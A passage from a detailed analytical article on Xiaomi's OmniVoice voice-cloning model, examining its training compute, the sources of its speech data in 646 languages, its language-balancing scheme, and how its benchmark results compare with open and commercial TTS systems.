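The masking result probably holds for low-resource languages, since learning from more tokens per recording should help at least as much when a language has only ten hours of recordings. The effect of the starting weights is harder to predict. Qwen3 is strongest in languages with a lot of written text, and many of the 646 have very little. In those languages, what it learned about vocabulary and grammar may be close to useless, although more general skills, such as linking a position in the output to the right part of the text, could still carry over. Comparing the two sets of starting weights on a dozen low-resource languages would settle much of this.

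Zhu and colleagues also tested only the smallest Qwen3, so a larger text model might give clearer speech or might only slow generation. They didn't try a text model that already uses context from both directions, like LLaDA, which would show whether switching from left-to-right processing hurts performance.

The computing time required probably explains some of these gaps. The published ablations, including one on removing noise from the reference clip, needed eight training runs besides the main Emilia model. If each took as long as that model, the eight runs used about 2,040 GPU-hours, more than the final multilingual model. Repeating one ablation on the full multilingual data would have taken nearly ten more days of training.

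### Training time and the "single day" claim

Zhu and colleagues trained both versions of OmniVoice on eight H800 GPUs, Nvidia's data-centre chips for the Chinese market:

| | OmniVoice-Emilia | OmniVoice |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 2 | 646 |
| Hours of speech | 100,000 | 581,000 |
| Updates | 300,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Training time | 1.33 days | 9.66 days |
| GPU-hours | about 255 | about 1,850 |

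This is a modest amount of computing for a model that covers so many languages. Nie and colleagues used 130,000 hours on the same type of GPU to train LLaDA, about 70 times as much, though LLaDA is more than ten times larger. The total for OmniVoice leaves out the training of Qwen3, whose published weights Zhu and colleagues used. It probably also leaves out converting the recordings into tokens, which is a separate stage in *OmniVoice Examples*, the developers' published training scripts.

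OmniVoice-Emilia exists mainly for research. It was trained on the same data as several competing models, so researchers can compare the designs without differences in data. Its weights are public, but Zhu and colleagues recommend them only for reproducing the paper's results. Users have to switch off noise removal and the language setting, because this version was trained with neither. The published scripts include its training recipe, which uses the same 300,000 updates and peak learning rate of 0.0001.

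The full model does better than OmniVoice-Emilia even in English and Chinese. On LibriSpeech-PC, its error rate is 1.30%, compared with 1.57%, and its speaker similarity is 0.729, compared with 0.697. It trained on nearly six times as much speech for almost seven times as many updates, so the improvement can't be attributed to the added languages. But the results show that adding 644 languages, with extra repetition of the rarest, didn't make the model worse in the two largest.

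Gizmochina reported Xiaomi's claim that OmniVoice can train on 100,000 hours of data in a single day. That amount of data matches OmniVoice-Emilia, the two-language version, which took 1.33 days to train. The claim therefore rounds down the two-language version's training time, and the model Xiaomi was announcing took more than seven times as long.

The claim does hold for speed, however. Each GPU handled up to 8,192 positions per update, and a second of speech uses 25 positions. If text used none, the eight GPUs would process about 44 minutes of speech per update and 218,000 hours over the whole Emilia run, or roughly two passes through the data. One pass through 100,000 hours would then take well under a day, even after allowing for some text. By the same estimate, the multilingual model went through its 581,000 hours at most two and a half times on average.

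## Where did the speech in 646 languages come from?

Zhu and colleagues took all 581,000 hours of speech for OmniVoice from collections that other groups had published, many of them for training speech recognisers. The paper counts 50 collections, though its appendix lists 49. A few huge collections supply most of the hours, but most of the languages come from much smaller ones.

### Web audio, volunteers, parliaments and books

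Most of the hours probably come from the web. One source is Emilia, the collection behind the two-language version of OmniVoice. Another is YODAS, a collection of YouTube audio in about 140 languages. Two collections on the list, Emilia-YODAS and YODAS-Granary, derive from YODAS, and Zhu and colleagues don't mention removing duplicates, so some recordings may count twice towards the total. Web audio offers a huge range of voices at little cost, but the speakers didn't record themselves for a dataset.

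Common Voice, a project of the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, instead uses volunteers who read sentences aloud and know that they are contributing to speech technology. But Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 24.0*, the datasheet for the Abkhaz recordings, gives speech recognition as the intended use and also allows for language learning and revitalisation. It doesn't list speech synthesis as either an intended or a forbidden use, but it forbids attempts to identify the speakers.

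Volunteer collections can grow quickly. That release had 92 hours of Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus. The next one, Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026), came out in March, about three weeks before OmniVoice, and had 242 hours of Abkhaz from 1,300 speakers. OmniVoice trained on only 57 hours, so the team probably used an older release or filtered out part of the data.

EuroSpeech contains recordings of European parliaments. The recordings are useful because politicians speak for hours and many parliaments publish transcripts. They help explain why OmniVoice's data includes 2,795 hours of Croatian and 2,413 of Greek but only 117 of Hindi, which has many times more speakers than the other two combined. Audiobook collections such as LibriTTS for English and PhoAudiobook for Vietnamese supply clearer speech in several languages.

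The rest are mostly national and dialect collections. Twelve of the 49 are Arabic, including separate sets for Morocco, Jordan and the Emirates. Four are Tibetan, and KeSpeech covers Mandarin and eight of its subdialects. Zhu and colleagues also included collections of unusual voices, including those of very old people, children aged three to five, and people whispering.

### Ten hours at a time

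The Omnilingual ASR Corpus may account for about half of OmniVoice's languages but less than 1% of its audio. Meta commissioned it to help train a speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages. In *Omnilingual ASR*, Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) say they aimed to collect ten hours of speech in each of 350 to 400 languages, with one hour from each of ten native speakers. Local organisations recruited the speakers, often in remote areas, and paid them.

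The speakers had no script and answered questions such as whether it is better to have a few close friends or many casual acquaintances. The organisers could choose from more than 1,500 prompts, and speakers could skip any they found dull or uncomfortable. Many drifted off topic, including one who started by imagining life as a bird and ended up describing how the local birds nest.

This produced natural speech with hesitations and false starts, which speech recognisers have to handle. TTS developers usually prefer clear reading recorded in a quiet room. OmniVoice's pace and rhythm in these languages therefore come largely from spontaneous speech.

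Transcribing the recordings was harder. Some speakers had no device that supported their script, and others spoke the language fluently but were less comfortable writing it. In some places a typist transcribed the speech on site, while in others someone typed up handwritten notes later, far from the speaker. Many of the languages also lack a standard spelling, and Keren and colleagues list inconsistent spelling among the most frequent faults in the transcripts. OmniVoice learns pronunciation directly from spelling, so when a word is spelled several ways, the model has even fewer examples of each spelling to learn from.

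It is unclear whether the speakers agreed to this kind of use. The description of the recording process doesn't mention a consent procedure, or whether anyone told the speakers that their recordings could train software that generates speech. Meta paid for the recordings for use in speech recognition, then published them for anyone to download. Keren and colleagues told the speakers to leave out personal information and gave them a list of what that meant. Leaving out names and addresses gives limited protection, though, because a voice can identify a person.

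### Checking the labels

Linguists inspected at least a few files in every language, and trained technicians checked 279 languages in depth. In about half of the serious transcript faults, the text belonged to a different recording. In roughly another fifth, the transcript left out or summarised part of the speech. Keren and colleagues had faulty files redone where possible and otherwise excluded them.

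They also checked whether the recordings were in the right language. For 206 languages, they gave a few files from one contractor to speakers recruited by another, and found wrong language codes in 20. Arabic and Fula (a group of West and Central African languages) were especially difficult because the names for their varieties differ from place to place.

The part of the corpus that Meta used for training covers 348 languages, so about 140 didn't go through this test. If wrong codes were as common among those, about 14 more languages would have some mislabelled speech. That estimate is rough, because Keren and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about whole datasets from so few files. If OmniVoice was trained on mislabelled speech, a user who selects one language could get speech with the sounds of a neighbouring one, and only someone who speaks the language would notice.

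### How many languages depend on Meta's corpus?

Zhu and colleagues don't say how many of the 646 languages come from each collection. The training portion of Meta's collection has 3,350 hours in 348 languages, an average of 9.6 hours each. OmniVoice's list also has hundreds of languages with close to ten hours each. If all 348 are on the list and have no other source, 54% of OmniVoice's languages depend on 0.6% of its audio.

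The true number is probably lower, since some of the 348 also appear in other collections. Common Voice has a similar group of languages with about ten hours of speech each. A fund that Meta supported helped more than 170 new language communities join the project, and Keren and colleagues used 1,940 hours from it in 177 languages, an average of 11 hours each. The speech for a language with ten hours on OmniVoice's list could therefore come from either programme. Meta helped pay for both, and without them OmniVoice might cover only 200 or 300 languages.

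### From 206,061 hours to about one minute

The training audio includes 206,061 hours of English and 111,343 hours of Chinese, which together make up 55% of the total. Japanese (36,914 hours), Spanish (27,560) and Cantonese (13,302) bring the share to 68%.

The typical language has about ten hours. The table below counts the 177 languages with names from A to C and from U to Z, a little over a quarter of the full list:

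| Hours of training audio | Number of languages | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 3 | Votic, Ayacucho Quechua |
| 1 to 5 | 7 | Afrikaans, Yiddish |
| 5 to 15 | 127 | Burmese, Zulu |
| 15 to 100 | 20 | Armenian, Yoruba |
| 100 to 1,000 | 12 | Bengali, Welsh |
| Over 1,000 | 8 | Catalan, Vietnamese |

Nearly three-quarters of these languages have between 5 and 15 hours of audio. If the proportion is similar for languages in the rest of the alphabet, about 460 of the 646 languages are in this range, and together they have less than 1% of the audio.

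The languages at the bottom of the list have only minutes of speech. Tigrinya has 0.08 hours, or about five minutes, and Haitian Creole has 0.04 hours, or less than two and a half minutes. Macedo-Romanian, a Balkan language related to Romanian, has 0.02 hours, or just over a minute. That is enough for only a few sentences, which can't include every common combination of sounds.

The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much of it OmniVoice learned from. Icelandic, with fewer than half a million speakers, has 647 hours of speech, while Javanese, with tens of millions, has 11. The hours mostly reflect who has funded and published recordings.

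### Cleaning up the recordings

Audio from so many sources varies in quality, and a TTS model learns to reproduce any background noise or echo in its training recordings. Zhu and colleagues cleaned up degraded recordings with Sidon, a speech restoration model that reduces noise and echo. They don't say how many hours of audio they cleaned.

Restoration can introduce errors. When noise hides part of a sound, the restoration model infers the missing part from the speech it was trained on. If a language uses sounds that are rare in that speech, such as the clicks of Xhosa and Zulu or the creaky vowels that distinguish words in some Zapotec languages of Mexico, the model could mistake them for noise or make them more like familiar sounds. OmniVoice would then learn a slightly wrong pronunciation from audio that sounds clean. This is a risk in principle, and Zhu and colleagues report no test of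 it. Comparing versions of OmniVoice trained with and without restoration in a few such languages would show whether it matters.

Some audio faults cannot be repaired. In Meta's checks, cut-off speech accounted for 16% of the serious audio problems and other people's voices for 11%. Removing noise cannot restore a missing word, and a restoration model may keep a second voice because it is also speech.

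The team filtered the transcripts with rules it had developed for ZipVoice-Dialog, which discard clearly invalid text. These rules suit 646 languages because nobody has to read the text, but they cannot detect when a normal sentence is paired with the wrong recording. Catching that mistake requires comparing the text with the sound, usually with a speech recogniser, and recognisers are least reliable in the languages with the least data. Zhu and colleagues list inconsistent transcripts and uneven sound quality among OmniVoice's limitations, and expect better-curated data to improve the model substantially.

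### Repeating the rare languages

If the team had used the data as it stood, the network would have heard 20,000 hours of English for every hour of a typical language. They reduced the gap by repeating recordings in languages with less data. The number of repetitions r_i for language i is

r_i = max(1, round((D_max / D_i)^(1 − β)))

D_i is the language's hours, and D_max is the most hours for any language, which is 206,061 for English. β controls how much to even out the languages' shares. At 1, every language keeps its natural share, and at 0, all get about the same amount. Zhu and colleagues chose 0.8, so the exponent is 0.2.

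For a language with ten hours, D_max / D_i is 20,606. Raised to the power 0.2, this gives 7.3, so the training data includes each recording seven times. For other languages, the formula gives:

| Language | Hours | Repetitions | Hours after repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 206,061 | 1 | 206,061 |
| Spanish | 27,560 | 1 | 27,560 |
| Cantonese | 13,302 | 2 | 26,605 |
| Belarusian | 1,809 | 3 | 5,428 |
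| Welsh | 131 | 4 | 525 |
| Abkhaz | 57 | 5 | 286 |
| Tigrinya | 0.08 | 19 | 1.5 |
| Haitian Creole | 0.04 | 22 | 0.9 |

After repetition, English still has about 2,900 times as much audio as a ten-hour language. The roughly 460 languages with 5 to 15 hours rise from under 1% of the training data to at most about 5%. Haitian Creole still has less than an hour.

This correction is milder than the one Keren and colleagues used when they trained the speech encoder for Meta's recogniser, where they balanced languages with an exponent equivalent to a β of 0.5. With that value, OmniVoice's formula would repeat the speech in a ten-hour language 144 times. Zhu and colleagues write that they chose 0.8 to maintain quality in the largest languages while giving the small ones enough exposure, but they publish no results for other values.

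Repetition also adds no new words or voices. At the training speed estimated earlier, training went through each recording in a ten-hour language up to about 17 times, and the two and a half minutes of Haitian Creole about 50 times. OmniVoice masks different tokens each time, which should make it harder for the network to memorise the recordings. But if a sound combination doesn't occur in the Haitian Creole recordings, the network can only infer it from other languages.

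### What counts as a supported language

The list includes any language with training audio, however little. It also separates languages more finely than most people would, using codes from ISO 639-3, an international standard with more than 7,000 codes. More than a dozen entries are forms of Arabic, more than a dozen are forms of Quechua, and at least ten are forms of Mixtec, from southern Mexico. These distinctions can be useful. Speakers of distant Quechua varieties can struggle to understand each other, so a single "Quechua" voice would be wrong for most of them. But the list also counts Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian as three languages, although their speakers understand each other easily.

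A few entries overlap. Norwegian has 3,850 hours, and Norwegian Bokmål, the main written form of the same language, has a separate entry with 12.7. The list also includes both Yiddish and Eastern Yiddish. Keren and colleagues left out such umbrella codes where they could, to avoid counting a language twice. Chinese, by contrast, has a single entry of 111,343 hours, which probably include Sichuanese and other Mandarin dialects. The list also has at least two invented languages, Toki Pona and Interlingua, each with more training audio than Amharic, which has tens of millions of speakers.

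OmniVoice could cover this many languages partly because it works from ordinary spelling, without pronunciation rules for each language. Qwen3's tokenizer can split text in any script, but its vocabulary reflects the languages common in Qwen3's training data. In a rarer language, it tends to break words into small fragments that don't match syllables or meaningful parts, and the network has to learn how these fragments sound from ten hours of speech.

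The missing rules affect how OmniVoice reads numbers. In the project's instructions, Zhu and colleagues say it may read "2345" one digit at a time, so they recommend writing numbers out in words. An optional add-on does this automatically, using a dedicated tool for Chinese and English and a simpler one for other languages that handles only whole numbers.

The model accepts any text with any language label, so it can also seem to speak a language when it isn't. Strands OmniVoice's *The 646-language showcase*, a web page by a developer who built a tool on the model, has a clip for every entry on the list. Only about 30 use translated text. In the others, OmniVoice reads an English sentence labeled as another language, which at best produces English with a foreign accent.

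## Does it beat other speech systems in widely spoken languages?

In English and Chinese, OmniVoice matched or beat most of the open voice-cloning models that Xiaomi's team tested it against, usually by small margins. Across 24 widely spoken languages, its clones sounded closer to the original voices than two commercial systems' clones did, but it had the lowest error rate in only eight of them. Several newer models now score better on some of the same tests, though none supports close to 646 languages.

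### English and Chinese

Zhu and colleagues compared OmniVoice with seven models whose weights are public. Qwen3-TTS, CosyVoice3, VoxCPM and IndexTTS2 are autoregressive. F5-TTS, ZipVoice and MaskGCT are non-autoregressive and were trained on Emilia, the same dataset used for the two-language OmniVoice-Emilia.

The comparison used LibriSpeech-PC and Seed-TTS. *MiniMax-Speech* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company MiniMax about its own cloning model, reports that Seed-TTS has about 1,000 English and 2,000 Chinese samples.

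| Model | Training hours | WER, LibriSpeech-PC | SIM-o | WER, Seed-TTS English | SIM-o | CER, Seed-TTS Chinese | SIM-o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVoice | 581,000 | 1.30% | 0.729 | 1.60% | 0.741 | 0.84% | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-TTS | 5,000,000 | 1.60% | 0.704 | 1.54% | 0.708 | 1.15% | 0.766 |
| CosyVoice3 | 1,000,000 | 1.59% | 0.694 | 2.17% | 0.696 | 1.14% | 0.778 |
| VoxCPM | 1,800,000 | 1.74% | 0.717 | 1.92% | 0.731 | 0.99% | 0.772 |
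| IndexTTS2 | 55,000 | 2.35% | 0.700 | 2.33% | 0.706 | 1.05% | 0.764 |
| F5-TTS | 100,000 | 1.89% | 0.655 | 1.85% | 0.664 | 1.53% | 0.750 |
| ZipVoice | 100,000 | 1.64% | 0.668 | 1.70% | 0.697 | 1.40% | 0.751 |
| MaskGCT | 100,000 | 2.26% | 0.691 | 2.88% | 0.713 | 2.40% | 0.773 |
| Real recordings | | 1.87% | 0.690 | 2.14% | 0.734 | 1.25% | 0.755 |

OmniVoice has the best score in four of the six columns. CosyVoice3 is ahead by 0.001 on Chinese similarity, and Qwen3-TTS is ahead by 0.06 percentage points on English errors in Seed-TTS. OmniVoice and Qwen3-TTS are effectively tied on English errors, since 0.06 points is about six words in the entire test if the sentences average ten words. OmniVoice's other published score on this test, 1.53% with the same 32 steps, would put it just ahead.

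That tie is with a small version of Qwen3-TTS, however. Zhu and colleagues list its total size as 1.1 billion parameters, while other developers have tested a version with 1.7 billion. Three sources give Seed-TTS results for the larger one:

| Source | English WER | Chinese CER |
|---|---|---|
| *X-Voice* (2026) | 1.08% | 0.92% |
| *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* (2026) | 1.23% | 1.22% |
| *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) | 1.24% | 0.77% |

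All three put the larger Qwen3-TTS ahead of OmniVoice in English. In Chinese, one puts Qwen3-TTS ahead and two put OmniVoice ahead. The Chinese figures for what should be nearly the same model differ by 0.45 points, perhaps because the testers used different variants or settings. Many of the gaps between rival models in the main comparison are smaller than 0.45 points.

OmniVoice does less well on UTMOS, the automatic estimate of naturalness. Qwen3-TTS leads on all three test sets, with 4.41 against OmniVoice's 4.28 on LibriSpeech-PC, 4.16 against 3.91 on Seed-TTS English, and 3.46 against 3.11 on Seed-TTS Chinese. CosyVoice3 ties with OmniVoice on LibriSpeech-PC and beats it on the other two.

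OmniVoice-Emilia, the two-language model, is the best overall of the non-autoregressive models trained on the same data. Zhu and colleagues write that it "surpasses" all the others, but it does so on only six of its nine scores. ZipVoice makes slightly fewer errors on Seed-TTS English (1.70% against 1.72%) and has a higher UTMOS in Chinese, and MaskGCT has a higher similarity score in Chinese (0.773 against 0.765).

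The comparison also leaves out closed models, some of which already had higher voice similarity, so OmniVoice's lead on that measure was only among open models. *MiniMax-Speech* reports that ByteDance's Seed-TTS, which shares its name with the test set, scored 0.762 in English and 0.796 in Chinese. Both scores are higher than OmniVoice's, although Seed-TTS made more errors.

### Why a clone can score higher than a real recording

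On LibriSpeech-PC, OmniVoice's clones have an average similarity (SIM-o) of 0.729 to the reference clip, while other real recordings of the same speakers average 0.690. SIM-o measures closeness to one clip, so the higher score doesn't mean that a clone sounds more like the speaker than the speaker does. When people record a second sentence, they may speak faster, sit further from the microphone or be in a different mood. OmniVoice works only from the clip, so it reproduces that recording's pace, pitch and room sound along with the voice. For the same reason, noise removal lowered the two-language model's SIM-o from 0.697 to 0.668, although UTMOS rose from 4.23 to 4.32.

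Error rates can also favour synthetic speech. OmniVoice has a WER of 1.30% on LibriSpeech-PC, while the real recordings have 1.87%. Human readers sometimes mumble or misread a word, and their recordings contain noise, while a TTS model tends to produce regular speech that is easy to transcribe. Once a model does better than real recordings, lowering its error rate further may not help listeners much.

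### What listeners preferred

Zhu and colleagues also asked people to rate English and Chinese samples for quality (CMOS), with real recordings as the zero point, and for similarity to the clip (SMOS):

| | CMOS (−3 to 3) | SMOS (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| OmniVoice | 0.44 ± 0.16 | 3.80 ± 0.17 |
| OmniVoice-Emilia | 0.42 ± 0.15 | 3.58 ± 0.18 |
| Qwen3-TTS | 0.40 ± 0.16 | 3.65 ± 0.18 |
| ZipVoice | −0.30 ± 0.16 | 3.35 ± 0.19 |
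| MaskGCT | −0.38 ± 0.17 | 3.20 ± 0.18 |
| Real recordings | 0.00 | 3.02 ± 0.20 |

Listeners rated OmniVoice highest for both quality and similarity, but its lead over Qwen3-TTS is well within the margins of error for quality, and the two systems' ranges overlap for similarity. OmniVoice clearly beats ZipVoice and MaskGCT. Qwen3-TTS scored clearly higher than OmniVoice on UTMOS, but listeners rated the two about equally, which weakens the UTMOS result.

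The listeners preferred OmniVoice to real recordings, which they rated lowest for similarity. In a separate test by the X-Voice developers, Chinese listeners also rated real recordings below synthetic speech, giving them 3.91 out of 5 for intelligibility and Qwen3-TTS 4.69. Ordinary recordings with background noise and uneven delivery are easy to beat, so the preference for OmniVoice doesn't show that it can match a good studio reading.

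Zhu and colleagues don't say how many people took part, whether they were native speakers, how they were recruited or how many samples each heard. They also give one combined result for the two languages, so a strong result in one could hide a weakness in the other. The test included only one of the four autoregressive rivals, Qwen3-TTS. The X-Voice developers do say that ten native speakers rated 20 samples per language in their listening test, but they finished it before OmniVoice came out, so OmniVoice isn't included.

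### The 24-language comparison

Xiaomi bases its claim to outperform commercial systems on a test set that MiniMax built, with 100 sentences in each of 24 languages. In each language, the model clones the voices of one man and one woman from Common Voice recordings, and each cloned voice reads 50 sentences. Zhu and colleagues ran OmniVoice on this set and compared its results with published scores for two commercial models, MiniMax-Speech and ElevenLabs' Multilingual v2.

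The averages look decisive, but they depend heavily on a few languages. The medians and partial averages below follow from the published scores for each language:

| | OmniVoice | MiniMax-Speech | ElevenLabs Multilingual v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error rate | 2.85% | 3.77% | 10.95% |
| Median error rate | 2.12% | 1.96% | 1.80% |
| Average without Thai, Vietnamese, Cantonese and Chinese | 2.22% | 2.53% | 2.40% |
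| Average without those four and Japanese | 2.12% | 2.48% | 1.96% |
| Languages with the lowest error rate | 8 | 5 | 11 |
| Average SIM-o | 0.830 | 0.766 | 0.655 |
| Languages with the highest SIM-o | 24 | 0 | 0 |

The median ranks the three systems in the opposite order from the average. In most languages all three have low error rates, and ElevenLabs most often has the lowest, but in a few languages it fails badly:

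| Language | OmniVoice | MiniMax-Speech | ElevenLabs Multilingual v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 3.98% | 2.70% | 73.94% |
| Vietnamese | 1.37% | 0.88% | 73.42% |
| Cantonese | 17.71% | 34.11% | 51.51% |
| Chinese | 1.01% | 2.25% | 16.03% |
| Japanese | 4.03% | 3.52% | 10.65% |
| Hindi | 4.33% | 6.96% | 5.83% |
| French | 3.35% | 4.10% | 5.22% |
| English | 1.56% | 2.16% | 2.34% |
| Spanish | 1.03% | 1.03% | 1.08% |
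| German | 0.96% | 1.91% | 0.57% |
| Turkish | 2.17% | 1.52% | 0.70% |
| Romanian | 2.42% | 2.88% | 1.35% |

The first four languages account for 82% of the errors in ElevenLabs' average. The error rate was 73% in Thai and Vietnamese, so the recogniser got only about one word in four right, which suggests that Multilingual v2 was barely prepared for those languages. That is a good reason to choose another system for Thai, but the 10.95% average is misleadingly high for someone who needs German or Turkish.

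Cantonese has a similar effect on the comparison with MiniMax. It accounts for about three-quarters of OmniVoice's 0.92-point lead, and without it the average error rates are 2.20% for OmniVoice and 2.45% for MiniMax. The Cantonese scores are also the least reliable, because most of the errors counted against OmniVoice were Whisper's transcription mistakes. With SenseVoice-Small as the recogniser, OmniVoice's error rate is 2.3%. Zhu and colleagues kept the Whisper figure in the average so that all three systems were scored with the same recogniser, and they didn't rescore the commercial systems' audio. OmniVoice may well be better in Cantonese, but the size of its lead there is unknown.

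Small differences in the other languages also mean little. If a sentence averages 15 words, each language's test has about 1,500 words, and a single wrong word adds 0.07 percentage points to the error rate. OmniVoice and MiniMax are effectively tied in Spanish, at 1.026% and 1.029%.

The similarity results are much more consistent across languages, so the average is a fair summary. OmniVoice scored higher than both rivals in every language, and its lead over MiniMax ranged from 0.022 in Russian to 0.173 in French.

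The test may have favored OmniVoice, though, because MiniMax cloned the voices without giving its model transcripts of the clips, whereas OmniVoice normally uses them. On Seed-TTS, a transcript raised MiniMax-Speech's similarity from 0.692 to 0.738 in English and from 0.783 to 0.799 in Chinese, where OmniVoice scored 0.777. It also raised the error rate from 1.65% to 1.90% in English and from 0.83% to 0.99% in Chinese. With transcripts, MiniMax would probably have come closer to OmniVoice on similarity and fallen further behind on errors. OmniVoice would probably still lead on similarity, because its average lead over the 24 languages is 0.064, larger than either gain.

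The test voices came from Common Voice, which is also part of OmniVoice's training data. Zhu and colleagues don't say whether they removed the test speakers from the training data, so OmniVoice may have trained on some of the voices it had to clone.

MiniMax published all the commercial scores in May 2025, more than ten months before OmniVoice came out. It tested both its own model and its competitor's, Multilingual v2, on sentences it had chosen. Both systems were strong at the time. On 12 May 2025, MiniMax-Speech ranked first and Multilingual v2 fifth on a public leaderboard where people compare voices. OpenAI's TTS-1 HD was only two points behind MiniMax-Speech, but the 24-language comparison doesn't include it.

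Gizmochina reported that OmniVoice outperformed "several commercial systems" across 24 languages in both similarity and intelligibility. There were only two, and OmniVoice did beat both in similarity. It beat them in intelligibility only on average, and in 16 of the languages at least one of them made fewer errors.

### Tests by other developers

The best outside evidence comes from *X-Voice*, a paper describing a smaller cloning model released in May 2026. It compares OmniVoice with Qwen3-TTS, Fish Audio S2, MOSS-TTS, LEMAS-TTS and two versions of X-Voice on its own test set of 30 languages, 24 European and six Asian. Some of the other systems support only a few of these languages.

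OmniVoice had the highest similarity in all 30 languages. It had the lowest error rate in 12, including Indonesian, Thai, Japanese, Portuguese, Dutch, Polish and Swedish. One of the X-Voice versions had the lowest error rate in another 12, Qwen3-TTS in five and Fish Audio S2 in one. The X-Voice developers had no reason to favor a rival, so their results are stronger evidence than Xiaomi's own. They also fit the 24-language test, where OmniVoice had the highest similarity in every language but the lowest error rate in only some.

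OmniVoice's average error rate over the 30 languages is 7.9%, compared with 8.2% for the first version of X-Voice. Maltese inflates both figures. The speech recogniser got 76% of the words wrong in real Maltese recordings and 71% in OmniVoice's speech, so the Maltese score mostly reflects the recogniser's own errors.

OmniVoice does less well when the clip and the new text are in different languages. The X-Voice developers tried ten such combinations, and OmniVoice wasn't the best in any of them:

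| Clip → new speech | OmniVoice | X-Voice, second version | Qwen3-TTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean → Russian | 11.56% | 2.58% | 4.63% |
| Italian → Chinese | 7.58% | 3.11% | 2.44% |
| Russian → Korean | 5.36% | 3.00% | 14.15% |
| Chinese → Italian | 4.76% | 3.91% | 2.79% |
| English → Italian | 4.48% | 4.70% | 2.69% |
| Italian → English | 2.44% | 2.31% | 2.38% |
| Average of all ten | 5.12% | 3.09% | 4.96% |

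OmniVoice's error rate in Russian was 3.12% with a Russian clip and nearly four times that with a Korean speaker. The X-Voice developers attribute some of the errors in this test to the speaker's accent carrying over into the new language and causing recognition errors. OmniVoice's length estimate may also contribute, since it is less reliable when the clip and the text use different scripts. OmniVoice did best with the combination of Italian and English, which share a script, so the results are consistent with this explanation. Testing the particular pair of languages would help anyone planning to use OmniVoice for dubbing.

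The *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* offers another comparison. VoxCPM2 is the successor to VoxCPM, with 2 billion parameters and 30 languages. Its developers ran it on MiniMax's 24-language test and listed published results for Fish Audio S2, but they left OmniVoice out of that comparison. Its own scores fill the gap:

| MiniMax's 24-language test | OmniVoice | Fish Audio S2 | VoxCPM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
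| Average error rate | 2.85% | 4.40% | 6.79% |
| German | 0.96% | 0.55% | 0.68% |
| Japanese | 4.03% | 2.76% | 4.63% |
| Arabic | 1.39% | 3.50% | 13.05% |
| Hindi | 4.33% | 14.64% | 19.70% |
| Romanian | 2.42% | 10.74% | 21.58% |
| Vietnamese | 1.37% | 7.41% | 3.31% |

Fish Audio S2 makes fewer errors than OmniVoice in 13 of the 24 languages, so this average, too, depends heavily on a few bad results, all of them from OmniVoice's rivals. VoxCPM2 had no training data in Romanian, which explains its score there. OmniVoice's error rate is 4.33% or lower in every one of the 24 languages except Cantonese. For a user who works in many languages, that consistency may matter more than a slightly better score in German.

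OmniVoice and VoxCPM2 score almost the same on similarity, averaging 0.830 and 0.823. OmniVoice scores higher in 14 languages and VoxCPM2 in nine, and they tie in Japanese.

The VoxCPM2 developers suggest that Whisper's limited accuracy explains part of VoxCPM2's high error rates in Arabic and Hindi. When they used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to transcribe a different set of sentences, the rates fell to 1.23% and 0.79%. However, these are character error rates, which are usually lower than word error rates because one wrong letter makes a whole word count as wrong. Whisper transcribed OmniVoice's Arabic with a 1.39% error rate on the original test, so it can transcribe clear Arabic speech accurately. VoxCPM2's pronunciation probably accounts for much of the gap.

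### Newer models in English and Chinese

By July 2026, several models had higher similarity than OmniVoice on Seed-TTS. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, which describes a newer system from the Qwen team, gives these results for four of them:

| Model | English WER | SIM-o | Chinese CER | SIM-o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVoice | 1.60% | 0.741 | 0.84% | 0.777 |
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS | 1.54% | 0.762 | 0.84% | 0.792 |
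| Dots.TTS | 1.30% | 0.771 | 0.94% | 0.810 |
| LongCat-AudioDiT | 1.50% | 0.786 | 1.09% | 0.818 |
| VoxCPM2 | 1.84% | 0.753 | 0.97% | 0.795 |

Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS, LongCat-AudioDiT, Dots.TTS and VoxCPM2 all beat OmniVoice on voice similarity in both languages. None makes fewer errors than OmniVoice in Chinese, and only Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS matches it. OmniVoice is competitive for a model with 0.8 billion parameters, since LongCat-AudioDiT has 3.5 billion and Dots.TTS and VoxCPM2 have 2 billion each.

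Fish Audio S2 may make fewer errors than any of these. Its developers reported error rates of 0.99% in English and 0.54% in Chinese. When the X-Voice developers tested the model, they measured 1.37% and 1.14%, which would put it ahead of OmniVoice only in English. Results that developers report for their own models deserve some caution. That includes OmniVoice's Seed-TTS scores, which the X-Voice developers copied from Zhu and colleagues without repeating the test.

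The similarity ranking also depends on which speaker-recognition network computes it. The Qwen team scored several models with two networks, WavLM and ERes2Net, and the results often conflicted. On Seed-TTS Chinese, LongCat-AudioDiT beats CosyVoice3 by 0.818 to 0.781 with WavLM, but loses by 0.806 to 0.837 with ERes2Net. VoxCPM2 scores above real recordings with one network and below them with the other. Zhu and colleagues used only a network based on WavLM, and the Qwen team didn't test OmniVoice. OmniVoice's lead in similarity over older models is large and consistent, but it is unknown whether that lead would hold with a different network.

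### The commercial systems of late 2026

ElevenLabs and MiniMax have both replaced the models that OmniVoice beat. The Qwen team tested the new models, ElevenLabs v3 and MiniMax-Speech 2.8, in 16 languages. ElevenLabs v3 had error rates of 3.4% in Thai, 4.1% in Vietnamese and 4.5% in Chinese, while MiniMax-Speech 2.8 had 1.7%, 1.6% and 3.4%. The sentences and voices differ from those in MiniMax's test, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, but the failures that dominated ElevenLabs's old average have clearly gone.

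ElevenLabs still seems weaker at matching voices. On difficult Chinese and English samples, v3 had similarity scores of 0.503 and 0.489, compared with 0.746 and 0.721 for MiniMax. Any clear advantage OmniVoice keeps over ElevenLabs in widely spoken languages is probably in how closely the clone resembles the speaker.

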